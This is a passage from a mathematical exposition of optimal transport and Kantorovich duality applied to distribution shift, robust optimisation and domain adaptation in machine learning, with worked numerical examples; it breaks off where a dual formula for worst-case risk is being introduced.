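# Optimal transport and Kantorovich duality for adversarial and distributional shift in machine learning

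## Couplings, transport costs and Wasserstein distances

Optimal transport is the mathematical study of how to rearrange one distribution of mass into another at the lowest cost. In machine learning the mass is probability, and the minimum cost measures how far apart two distributions are. Researchers use this measure to study distribution shift, which occurs when a model is trained on data from one distribution and then applied to data from another. They rely heavily on Kantorovich duality, a theorem that turns the search for a lowest-cost rearrangement into a search over functions.

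### Training on one distribution, deploying on another

A loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on a data point $z$, which is usually an input together with its correct label. The expected loss under a distribution $P$, written $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, Z)]$, is the average loss over points drawn from $P$. The true $P$ is unknown, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over $n$ collected samples. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts mass $1/n$ on each sample. Minimising it does not by itself limit the loss under another distribution $Q$.

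$P$ and $Q$ can differ for several reasons. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions malicious actors who manipulate data to undermine a trained model, and the more innocent case of a model whose target data differ slightly from its source data. An attacker might, for example, change a few pixels so that a classifier misreads a road sign. For the second case, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, which changes contrast and brightness across the whole population of images. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists distribution shift as a source of unacceptable errors in foundation models, despite their scale.

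Surveys usually classify shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, as in the night-time example. Under label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Optimal transport can do without these categories because it treats each input-label pair as one point and describes every shift as a movement of mass between points, although the result then depends heavily on the transport cost assigned to changing a label.

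### Couplings and their costs

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions on the same space. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$, also called a transport plan, is a joint distribution $\pi$ of two random points $(X, Y)$ such that $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) compare the two distributions to piles of sand. A coupling specifies how much sand goes from each origin to each destination to reshape the first pile into the second. It must account for all the sand in the first pile, counting sand that stays put as a move of length zero, and the result must match the second pile exactly.

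The ground cost $c(x, y)$ is the price of moving one unit of mass from $x$ to $y$. A coupling therefore has an average cost $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(X, Y)]$, and the optimal transport cost is the smallest such average:

$$\inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(X,Y)],$$

with the infimum over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$.

A small example makes the definition concrete. Let $P$ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $Q$ put half at 0 and half at 3. Take the distance $|x - y|$ as ground cost. Two of the couplings are deterministic, meaning that each starting point has a single destination:

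- The mass at 0 stays and the mass at 1 goes to 3. The average cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 1$.
- The mass at 0 goes to 3 and the mass at 1 goes to 0. The average cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 2$.

Every other coupling splits the mass at each point. If an amount $t$ stays at 0, with $t$ between 0 and ½, then the remaining $\tfrac12 - t$ at 0 moves to 3, the same amount moves from 1 to 0 to replace it, and $t$ moves from 1 to 3. The average cost is $2 - 2t$. Drawing $X$ and $Y$ independently corresponds to $t = \tfrac14$ and costs 1.5. The minimum is 1, at $t = \tfrac12$, which gives the first plan in the list. This agrees with a general result that Galichon and Henry (2026) explain in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*. On the real line, when the cost is convex in the displacement, an optimal plan fills the destinations in order from left to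 right, so no mass overtakes other mass.

Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 as moving piles of dirt to build structures at the least cost. His version admits only deterministic plans, so a plan may not exist. For example, if $P$ has all its mass at a single point and $Q$ has its mass at two, the mass at that single point must be split. Leonid Kantorovich rediscovered the problem in 1938 and gave it the probabilistic form above, which allows splitting, along with the duality theorem. His work laid foundations for linear programming and earned him a share of the 1975 Nobel prize in economics.

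Suppose $P$ has masses $p_i$ at finitely many points $x_i$ and $Q$ has masses $q_j$ at finitely many points $y_j$. A coupling is then a table of non-negative numbers $\gamma_{ij}$, the amounts moved from $x_i$ to $y_j$, with row sums $p_i$ and column sums $q_j$. The total cost $\sum_{ij} c(x_i, y_j)\gamma_{ij}$ and the constraints are linear in $\gamma_{ij}$, so minimizing the cost is a linear program. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) note in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that this is the classical transportation problem, which operations researchers have long solved for factories and warehouses.

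### Wasserstein distances

When the ground cost is a power of a distance $d$, the optimal cost yields a distance between distributions. For $p \ge 1$ the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big( \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(X,Y)^p\big] \Big)^{1/p}.$$

The root brings the result back to the units of $d$. Between distributions with finite $p$-th moments, $W_p$ is symmetric, vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, and obeys the triangle inequality. Between two distributions that each sit on a single point, it equals the distance between the points. (The name is a historical accident, as Galichon and Henry remark, since it was Kantorovich who used transport to define such a distance. Computer scientists often call $W_1$ the earth mover's distance.)

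In the two-point example, $W_1 = 1$. For $W_2$, the plan that leaves the mass at 0 in place has an average squared distance of $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$, while the crossed plan has $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 5$, so $W_2 = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The same plan is optimal for every $p$, and the distance is $2^{1 - 1/p}$, which increases towards 2 as $p$ grows.

That limit, $W_\infty(P, Q)$, is the smallest value, over all couplings, of the largest distance that any mass moves, ignoring sets of moves with probability zero. In the example it is 2, because the nearest source for the mass that ends up at 3 is at 1. Kuhn and colleagues prove in general that $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ increases and converges to $W_\infty$.

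The amount of mass that travels farthest has no effect on $W_\infty$. If $Q$ is changed so that only one thousandth of the mass moves from 1 to 3 and the rest stays where it was, $W_\infty$ is still 2, but $W_1$ drops to 0.002. A bound on $W_1$ limits only the average distance moved, so a shift within the bound can still send a few points a long way. A bound on $W_\infty$ limits each move separately, which is closer to the constraint on an attacker who may alter any image but only imperceptibly.

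### Distances that ignore how far mass moves

Statisticians have older measures of the difference between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. In the example the event "the outcome is 1" has probability 0.5 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, and no event has a larger gap, so total variation is 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is, for discrete distributions,

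$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_z Q(z) \log \frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}.$$

It is infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to a point to which $P$ gives none. Here $Q$ puts half its mass at 3, where $P$ has none. It is still infinite if we exchange the two distributions, because $P$ puts half its mass at 1, where $Q$ has none.

Now move the point at 3 to 1.01, so that $Q$ is almost the same as $P$ for any practical purpose.

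| Measure | Second point of $Q$ at 3 | Second point of $Q$ at 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 1 | 0.005 |
| $W_2$ | 1.414 | 0.007 |
| $W_\infty$ | 2 | 0.01 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kullback-Leibler, either direction | infinite | infinite |

The transport distances shrink with the gap. The other two do not change, because they depend only on whether points are identical, and 1.01 and 3 both differ from 1. Total variation is also a transport cost, with a ground cost of 1 for any move, whatever its length. In both columns half the mass has to leave the point 1, so the total cost is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

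Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, describe a continuous version of the same effect. One distribution is uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane, and the other is uniform on a copy of that segment shifted horizontally by $\theta$. $W_1$ equals $|\theta|$, while for every nonzero $\theta$ the total variation is 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. This matters for training image generators, the subject of the paper, because an algorithm that adjusts $\theta$ step by step gets no information from total variation or Kullback-Leibler divergence about which direction brings the segments together.

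The choice also affects which distributions a cautious modeller guards against. Gao and Kleywegt compare histograms of grey levels, from 0 to 255, for a true image, a low-contrast copy of it, and an image so dark that little is visible. Suppose the modeller has only the low-contrast copy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from that copy is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any divergence ball around the copy that contains the true histogram also contains the dark one. $W_1$ puts them in the sensible order, with 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one. The example favours transport, however, because loss of contrast moves pixels along the grey scale.

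Total variation is also uninformative when the starting distribution is a finite sample from a continuous one. The sampled points have probability zero under the continuous distribution, so the total variation distance between the two is 1 however large the sample is. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) points out that the Wasserstein distance stays finite and informative in this case. Any coupling of the two distributions gives an upper bound on it.

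If a modeller allows only distributions $Q$ with a finite divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ from the empirical distribution $P$ of the data, $Q$ can only reweight the samples already collected. A transport distance also allows outcomes that never occurred in training, and it increases with how far they lie from outcomes that did. Reweighting is sometimes the right model. If a hospital's patients grow older on average, it sees more of some familiar cases and fewer of others, and a KL divergence describes this change well. It can't describe the change when a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, because the brighter images are not among the training samples.

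Transport distance can also be large when total variation is small. If a distribution has all its mass at 0 and one thousandth of that mass moves to 1000, the total variation distance between the original and the new distribution is only 0.001, but $W_1$ is 1 and $W_2$ is about 31.6.

### Worst-case risk and distributionally robust optimisation

With a distance in hand, a modeller can state what a model should withstand. The nominal distribution $P$ is the modeller's best description of the data, usually the empirical distribution of the training set. The Wasserstein ball around it contains every distribution $Q$ whose transport cost from $P$ is at most a chosen budget, the radius $\rho$. The worst-case risk of a model is the largest expected loss that any distribution in the ball produces, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model for which this largest loss is smallest:

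$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \,:\, W_1(P, Q) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

Other distances can replace $W_1$. The formula describes a game in which the modeller chooses a model first, and an opponent who knows the model then picks the distribution. Even if no actual opponent exists, preparing for one gives the modeller a guarantee against any drift that stays inside the ball.

The damage a shift can do depends on how sharply the loss varies from point to point. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, d(x, y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. It is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance.

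Suppose again that $P$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and that the loss at $z$ is $z$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The expected loss under $P$ is 0.5. Over the $W_1$ ball of radius 1, the worst-case risk is 1.5, because moving mass an average distance of 1 can raise the average of $z$ by at most 1, and the earlier distribution $Q$, with half its mass at 3, reaches that limit. Over a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius, the worst-case risk never exceeds 1, the highest loss in the data, because all the mass must stay on 0 and 1. A total variation ball of any positive radius lets a fixed fraction of the mass move arbitrarily far along the line, so the worst-case risk is infinite. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most work on total variation avoids this by allowing only reweightings of the nominal distribution, which again limits the mass to outcomes already seen.

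DRO is older than its use of optimal transport. Histories of the field usually start with Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order, which assumed that the buyer knew only the mean and variance of demand and guarded against every distribution that shared them. Such a set can contain very different distributions, and it does not shrink to a single distribution as data accumulate. By contrast, the modeller can reduce the radius of a ball around the nominal distribution. At radius zero, the ball contains only the nominal distribution, and DRO becomes ordinary training.

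DRO addresses only changes that come after the modeller has chosen the model. If somebody has corrupted the training data beforehand, the nominal distribution is itself wrong. Blanchet and colleagues assign that problem to robust statistics, which looks for a favourable distribution near the corrupted data to try to undo the damage, whereas DRO looks for the worst distribution near the nominal one.

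## Kantorovich duality and bounds for a known target distribution

In the two-point example, where $P$ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1 and $Q$ has half at 0 and half at 3, one number describes each coupling, so we can find the minimum cost of 1 with a line of algebra. With a thousand points on each side, a coupling has a million entries. A solver may return a low-cost plan, but we can't tell from the plan alone whether another has a lower cost. Kantorovich's dual problem lets us determine this, and it also yields a bound on how much a model's loss can change between two distributions.

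### The dual problem

Suppose the owner of the mass considers hiring a contractor instead of paying the ground cost $c(x,y)$ directly. The contractor charges $f(x)$ for each unit collected at $x$ and $g(y)$ for each unit delivered to $y$. Either price may be negative, in which case the contractor pays the owner. The owner accepts only if no route becomes more expensive, so $f(x) + g(y) \le c(x,y)$ must hold for every pair of points. The dual problem asks for the contractor's largest possible income:

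$$\sup_{f,\,g} \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_P[f(X)] + \mathbb{E}_Q[g(Y)] \;:\; f(x) + g(y) \le c(x,y) \text{ for all } x, y \Big\}.$$

This income can't exceed the cost of any coupling $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(X)] + \mathbb{E}_Q[g(Y)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(X) + g(Y)] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(X,Y)].$$

The equality holds because $X$ has distribution $P$ and $Y$ has distribution $Q$ under $\pi$, and the inequality follows from the price constraint. Every admissible pair of prices therefore gives a lower bound on the transport cost, and every coupling gives an upper bound. If the bounds from a pair of prices and a coupling are equal, both the pair and the coupling are optimal.

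In the example, take $f(x) = -x$ and $g(y) = y$. The constraint holds because $y - x \le |x - y|$. The income is $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$, which equals the cost of leaving the mass at 0 in place and moving the mass at 1 to 3. That plan is therefore optimal, and there is no need to check the other couplings.

The same prices also show which routes make a bad plan too expensive. Call $c(x,y) - f(x) - g(y)$ the slack of a route. A coupling's cost exceeds the contractor's income by exactly its average slack. The crossed plan, which sends 0 to 3 and 1 to 0, costs 2. Its route from 0 to 3 has no slack, since the prices there add up to 3. On the route from 1 to 0, the prices add up to $-1$ and the cost is 1, so the slack is 2. Half the mass takes that route, which accounts for the whole excess of 1. In general, an optimal plan moves mass only along routes without slack when the prices are also optimal,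 which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves for continuous costs.

### Why the two values agree

For finitely many points, the minimum cost equals the maximum income by the duality theorem of linear programming. For continuous costs on compact spaces, Peyré gives a geometric argument. Let $t$ be a number slightly below the minimum cost. Each plan, of any total mass, gives triples made up of its two marginals and any number at least as large as its cost. The triples from all plans form a closed convex set that does not contain $(P, Q, t)$, because every plan from $P$ to $Q$ costs more than $t$. A hyperplane therefore separates the set from that point. After rescaling, the coefficients of the hyperplane are two price functions that satisfy the constraint and give an income greater than $t$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily close to the minimum cost, there is no gap between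 the minimum cost and the maximum income.

The theorem holds more generally, for non-negative lower semicontinuous costs on Polish spaces. A Polish space has a countable dense subset and a topology that comes from a complete metric. Euclidean space and any finite set of labels are examples. A cost is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along a sequence converging to that point, so it can only jump down at the limit. This class includes some useful discontinuous costs, such as one that is infinite for any change of label or any move longer than a fixed distance.

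Beiglböck and Schachermayer (2008), in *Duality for Borel measurable cost functions*, explain how duality for lower semicontinuous costs follows from duality for bounded continuous ones. A lower semicontinuous cost $c$ is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous costs $c_n$, each of which has no duality gap. Prices that are feasible for $c_n$ are also feasible for the larger cost $c$, so the dual value for $c$ is at least the minimum cost under every $c_n$. The set of couplings of $P$ and $Q$ is compact, so nearly optimal couplings for the successive $c_n$ have a subsequence that converges to some coupling $\pi$. The cost of $\pi$ under $c$ is at most the limit of the minimum costs under $c_n$, so there is no gap for $c$ either, and $\pi$ is an optimal plan. *Mutually c-Conjugate Potentials in Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2026) similarly proves duality for transport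 among more than two distributions by extending it from compact spaces to Polish ones.

Without lower semicontinuity, an optimal plan may not exist. In an example from Beiglböck and Schachermayer, $P$ and $Q$ are both uniform on $[0,1]$, and the cost is $(x-y)^2$ when $x \neq y$ and 1 when $x = y$. Moving all the mass by a tiny amount brings the total cost close to zero, but no plan makes it exactly zero. Duality still holds here, although it can fail for a measurable cost that is infinite on a large set.

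*Variational Analysis in the Wasserstein Hierarchy* (2025) points out that, by duality, the transport cost is a supremum of continuous functions of the two distributions, so it is lower semicontinuous under weak convergence (convergence of the averages of all bounded continuous functions). A sequence of distributions inside a Wasserstein ball therefore can't converge weakly to one outside it.

### Potentials and the c-transform

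Once the contractor has fixed the collection prices $f$, the best delivery prices follow. At each $y$ the constraint caps $g(y)$ at $c(x,y) - f(x)$ for every $x$, so the highest admissible choice is

$$f^c(y) = \inf_x \big\{ c(x,y) - f(x) \big\}.$$

This function is the c-transform of $f$. Replacing $g$ by $f^c$ never lowers the income, so the dual becomes a search over a single function. Peyré shows that alternately improving $f$ and $g$ in this way stops changing them after one full round, at a point that may be short of the optimum, so algorithms need a different method.

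A pair $(f, g)$ that attains the maximum is a pair of Kantorovich potentials. Potentials are never unique, because adding a constant to $f$ and subtracting it from $g$ gives another pair that attains the maximum. In the two-point example, they are not unique even if we fix the constant by making collection at 0 free. The collection price at 1 can then be any number $t$ between $-1$ and 1. The c-transform gives delivery prices of 0 at 0 and $2 - t$ at 3, so the income is $\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12(2 - t) = 1$ for every such $t$. The prices $-x$ and $y$ are the case $t = -1$.

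Potentials always exist for continuous costs on compact spaces. A c-transform varies no faster than the cost, so after fixing the additive constant, one can restrict the search to a compact family of functions, where the maximum is attained. *On the Uniqueness of Kantorovich Potentials* (2022) states an existence theorem for continuous costs on general Polish spaces, but the potentials may equal $-\infty$ at some points. Beiglböck and Schachermayer show that potentials may also fail to have finite expectations, even for the squared distance on the real line. They quote a condition from earlier work that rules this out for $W_p$ whenever both distributions have finite $p$-th moments.

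### The Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula

The dual simplifies when the ground cost is the distance $d$ itself. For each fixed $x$, the function $d(x,y) - f(x)$ has Lipschitz constant at most 1 in $y$, by the triangle inequality. An infimum of such functions has the same property, so every c-transform with finite values is 1-Lipschitz. Conversely, if $h$ is 1-Lipschitz, then $d(x,y) - h(x) \ge -h(y)$ for all $x$, with equality at $x = y$, and hence $h^c = -h$. The two price functions collapse into one function and its negative. Writing $f$ for the delivery price, we get the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula:

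$$W_1(P,Q) = \sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le 1} \; \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[f] - \mathbb{E}_P[f] \big\}.$$

It holds whenever both distributions have finite first moments. For the two-point example, the function $f(x) = x$ gives $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, the same certificate as before.

Other distances, called integral probability metrics, have the same form but use a different class of test functions. Allowing every measurable function with values between 0 and 1 gives total variation. Such a function can jump from 0 to 1 over any gap, so total variation ignores how far mass moves. A limit on the slope caps the function's change in proportion to the distance moved.

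### How much a shift can change the loss

Let the loss of a fixed model have Lipschitz constant $L$ as a function of the data point. Dividing it by $L$ gives an admissible test function, so

$$\big| \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)] \big| \le L \, W_1(P,Q).$$

Weak duality is enough to prove this bound. Under any coupling of $P$ and $Q$, the difference between the two expected losses is the average of $\ell(\theta,Y) - \ell(\theta,X)$, which is at most $L$ times the average distance moved, and minimizing over couplings turns that average distance into $W_1(P,Q)$. Strong duality shows that the bound cannot be improved using only $L$ and $W_1$, because for any $P$ and $Q$ some $L$-Lipschitz function comes arbitrarily close to attaining it.

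The bound is tight for a loss that increases at rate $L$ along every route of an optimal plan, or decreases at that rate along every route. The loss $z$ does this in the two-point example. The loss $|z - 2|$ also has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound again allows a change of 1, but its average is 1.5 under both distributions. Between 1 and 3, this loss falls and then rises by the same amount, so moving mass from 1 to 3 leaves the average unchanged.

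The bound can also be vacuous. A loss between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so if $L = 20$, the bound gives no information once $W_1$ exceeds 0.05. Since $L$ is a worst case over the whole space, one steep region can make the bound too loose to be useful even if no data come near it. For a classifier's error rate, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant on a continuous input space. Replacing it with a larger loss that ramps down over a margin gives a finite constant, but that constant grows as the margin narrows. Squared loss on an unbounded space has no finite constant either, and its average can change by an arbitrarily large amount even when $W_1$ is fixed. If $P$ has all its mass at 0 and $Q$ moves a fraction $1/R$ of it to $R$, then $W_1 = 1$ for every $R$, but the average of $z^2$ under $Q$ is $R$.

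If the range of the loss is also at most $B$, moving a point from $x$ to $y$ changes the loss by at most $\min(L\,d(x,y), B)$. Using this truncated distance as the ground cost gives a better bound. In the earlier example, where one thousandth of the mass moves from 0 to 1000, the $W_1$ bound with $L = B = 1$ is 1, while the truncated cost gives 0.001.

### Bounds for unlabelled target data

Here a data point is an input with its label, so computing $W_1(P,Q)$ requires labelled samples from both distributions. But with enough labelled samples from $Q$, the bound is of little use, because averaging the loss over them estimates the target loss directly. The interesting case is a target with inputs but no labels, such as images from a new hospital that no radiologist has annotated. This setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation, where $P$ is called the source and $Q$ the target. Jaeho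 Lee and Maxim Raginsky use such unlabelled samples to choose the radius of a Wasserstein ball, but most of the field compares the two sets of inputs directly.

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, derived a bound of this kind. Let $P_X$ and $Q_X$ be the distributions of the inputs, $\mathrm{err}_P(h)$ and $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ the expected losses of a classifier $h$ in each domain, and $\mathrm{err}_P(h,h')$ the expected loss when a second classifier $h'$ supplies the labels. Measuring disagreement between two classifiers requires no true labels, so the Lipschitz bound applies to it using inputs alone:

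$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h,h') \le \mathrm{err}_P(h,h') + W_1(P_X,Q_X).$$

The constant here is 1 because the paper assumes a disagreement loss that is 1-Lipschitz for the ground cost. The ground cost is the distance between two inputs after a kernel maps them into a feature space, and the loss must have norm at most 1 in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which guarantees the Lipschitz property. The assumption suits smooth scores better than hard decisions, since a continuous kernel generates only continuous functions, which excludes a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1.

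Now let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest combined error $J = \mathrm{err}_P(h^*) + \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*)$. Two uses of the triangle inequality for the loss, with the disagreement bound between them, give

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}_Q(h) &\le \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) + \mathrm{err}_Q(h,h^*) \\
&\le \mathrm{err}_Q(h^*) + \mathrm{err}_P(h,h^*) + W_1(P_X,Q_X) \\
&\le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + W_1(P_X,Q_X) + J.
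\end{aligned}$$

The published theorem replaces the true distributions with samples of sizes $N_P$ and $N_Q$ and adds a term of order $1/\sqrt{N_P} + 1/\sqrt{N_Q}$. This rate applies only above a minimum sample size, which can grow very quickly with the input dimension.

Labelled source data reveal the first term of the bound, and unlabelled inputs reveal the second. This suggests a training method: learn a feature map $\phi$ that makes the two domains look alike, together with a classifier that works on the source. Shen and colleagues published a method of this type in 2018. It trains a second network, the critic, to play the role of $f$ in the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula:

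$$\min_{\phi,\,h} \; \Big\{ \mathrm{err}_P(h \circ \phi) + \tau \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le 1} \big( \mathbb{E}_{P_X}[f(\phi(X))] - \mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[f(\phi(X))] \big) \Big\}.$$

The weight $\tau$ sets how much alignment counts relative to accuracy on the source. Any particular critic gives only a lower bound on $W_1$, so a low value may mean that the features match or that the critic is poor. Certifying that the distance is small requires a coupling. $W_1$ between features also depends on their scale. Multiplying every feature by 0.01 makes the distance a hundred times smaller, but a classifier that makes the same predictions from the shrunken features has a Lipschitz constant a hundred times larger, so the product in the bound stays the same.

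### The joint error

The remaining term, $J$, is the joint error (many papers write it as $\lambda$). It depends on the target labels, and aligning the features can make it worse. Suppose that inputs are numbers and that two classes, A and B, are equally common. In the source, A is at 0 and B is at 1. In the target, A is at 4 and B is at 3. A single rule labels all four points correctly by answering A if the input is more than 1.5 away from 2 and B otherwise. We compare three choices of feature for a classifier that puts its threshold midway between the two source classes.

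| Feature | Source A, B | Target A, B | $W_1$ between features | Source error | Target error | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 0, 1 | 4, 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Distance of the input from 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after division by 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The last two features both align the domains perfectly and allow a perfect source classifier. One solves the problem, but the other, the remainder, swaps the classes, so every target prediction is wrong. Any classifier on the remainder that is right about a feature value in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the joint error rises to 1. The source labels and target inputs are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these cannot identify the correct feature without an assumption about which alignments are plausible.

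Redko and colleagues discuss this danger, describing an extreme case in which transport maps positive source examples to negative target examples, and a milder one in which it maps a positive and a negative source example to the same target point. They recommend a penalty from earlier work that discourages transport plans from sending different source classes to the same place. This penalty addresses the milder case but does not prevent a complete swap of the classes, because a swap keeps them separate.

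A few target labels help considerably. In a further theorem, the same authors train on a mixture of labelled data, giving weight $w$ to the error on the target and $1 - w$ to the error on the source. The distance and the joint error then enter the bound multiplied by $2(1 - w)$, so trusting the target labels more makes both matter less. The cost is statistical noise. If a share $b$ of the labelled data comes from the target, the main sampling term is proportional to

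$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-b} + \frac{w^2}{b}}.$$

If 1% of the labels come from the target, this factor is 1 at $w = 0.01$ and 10 at $w = 1$. Using only the target labels ($w = 1$) removes the joint error from the bound but makes the sampling term ten times larger than at $w = 0.01$.

Without target labels, the obstacle seems permanent. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the known bounds and marks those containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data, including all the bounds based on Wasserstein distances. The survey also lists five papers, from 2010 to 2019, with impossibility results for unlabelled targets under covariate shift, where the same rule links inputs to labels in both domains. The example with four points is also a case of covariate shift, since one rule labels them all, but the source contains no evidence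 about how the rule labels the points at 3 and 4.

### Transporting inputs and labels together

If matching the inputs alone can scramble the labels, a natural response is to transport both. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, proposed a method, JDOT, that uses the ground cost

$$a\, d(x_1,x_2) + \mathcal{L}(y_1,y_2),$$

where $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance between inputs, $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss between labels, and $a$ sets the exchange rate. Target labels are missing, so the method uses the predictions $h(x_2)$ of the model under training in their place. It then looks for the model and the coupling that together make the total cost smallest.

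The algorithm alternates between two steps. In one, it fixes the model and solves an ordinary transport problem between labelled source points and target points with predicted labels. In the other, it fixes the coupling and trains the model on the target inputs. Each target input takes the labels of the source points coupled to it, weighted by the mass that the coupling moves between them. By default, Courty and colleagues set $a$ to one over the largest distance between a source and a target input, which worked very well in two of their three experiments.

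Their bound on the target error consists of the minimised transport cost, a sampling term, the joint error of a reference classifier $h^*$, and a new term. For a slope $s$, the new term bounds the probability that $h^*$ gives two coupled inputs labels that differ by more than $s$ times their distance. It is small if nearby inputs paired by the coupling usually share a label. The weight $a$ is proportional to $s$, so a larger $s$ makes the new term smaller and the transport cost larger.

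Applied to the four raw inputs above, JDOT gets every target label wrong. Pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 4 gives an average squared distance of 9, while the correct pairing, 0 with 4 and 1 with 3, gives 10. The model can predict whatever labels the coupling assigns, so the label loss is zero in both cases and JDOT chooses the pairing with the smaller distance. The theorem still holds but doesn't rule out this failure. If the labels are coded as 0 and 1 and the label loss is the absolute difference, so that $a = s$, the transport cost is $9s$. This is at least 1 when $s$ is $1/9$ or more, and for smaller $s$ the new term equals 1, so the bound never drops below an error of 100%. JDOT assumes that corresponding points are close, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

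Pixel distance is a questionable measure of how similar two images are. *DeepJDOT* (2018) raises this objection and also notes that the coupling has an entry for every pair of source and target samples, which is too many for large datasets. It instead computes small couplings between batches during training and measures distance between features in the deeper layers of the network. This makes the distance more meaningful but reintroduces the risk in the table, because training now adjusts the features to make the domains match.

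### When the model moves the data

So far the target distribution has been fixed before training, but deploying a model sometimes changes it. If a lender's model penalises applicants for holding many credit cards, some will close a few before they apply. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for such cases in 2020.

Let $Q_\theta$ be the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$, and assume that it responds gradually, with

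$$W_1(Q_\theta, Q_{\theta'}) \le s\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for some sensitivity $s$. By the Lipschitz bound, replacing the deployed model $\theta$ by $\theta'$ changes the expected loss of any fixed model by at most $L s \|\theta - \theta'\|$.

The same inequality shows when repeated retraining settles down. Suppose a lender retrains after each deployment by minimising the expected loss on the data that the last model produced. Assume that the expected loss is strongly convex in the parameters with constant $m$, so that its gradient grows at a rate of at least $m$ away from the minimum, and that the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant $\beta$ in the data point. Now compare the data from two deployments, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Applying the Lipschitz bound to the gradient instead of the loss, we find that the gradients of the two expected losses differ by at most $\beta s \|\theta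 - \theta'\|$ at any given parameters. At the minimiser for $\theta'$ one of these gradients is zero, so the other is at most that large, and by strong convexity the two minimisers lie within

$$\frac{\beta s}{m}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

of each other. If $s < m/\beta$, every round of retraining shrinks the differences by a constant factor, and the process converges to a model that is optimal for the data it generates itself. That model need not be the best one to deploy, because a different model might do better on the different data that it would produce.

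The example of mean estimation shows that the threshold is sharp. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, for which $\beta = m = 1$, and suppose that deploying $\theta$ shifts the whole population so that its mean is $1 + s\theta$. Each retraining sets $\theta$ to the current mean. Starting from $\theta = 0$ with $s = 0.5$, the successive values are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and they converge to 2. With $s = 2$, they are 1, 3 and 7, and grow without limit.

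## The dual formula for worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball

Bounding the loss on a particular target distribution requires data from that target. A modeller who doesn't know how the data will change can instead set a limit $\rho$ on the transport cost and consider the worst-case risk over all distributions within that limit of the nominal distribution $P$. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, the risk rises by at most $L\rho$ over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$. This bound is often loose and doesn't apply to a classifier's error rate, but a second use of duality gives the exact worst-case risk.

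### The formula

Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss of a fixed model at the data point $z$, and let $T_c(P,Q)$ be the optimal transport cost between $P$ and $Q$ for a ground cost $c$ with $c(x,x) = 0$. Under mild conditions, for every $\rho > 0$,

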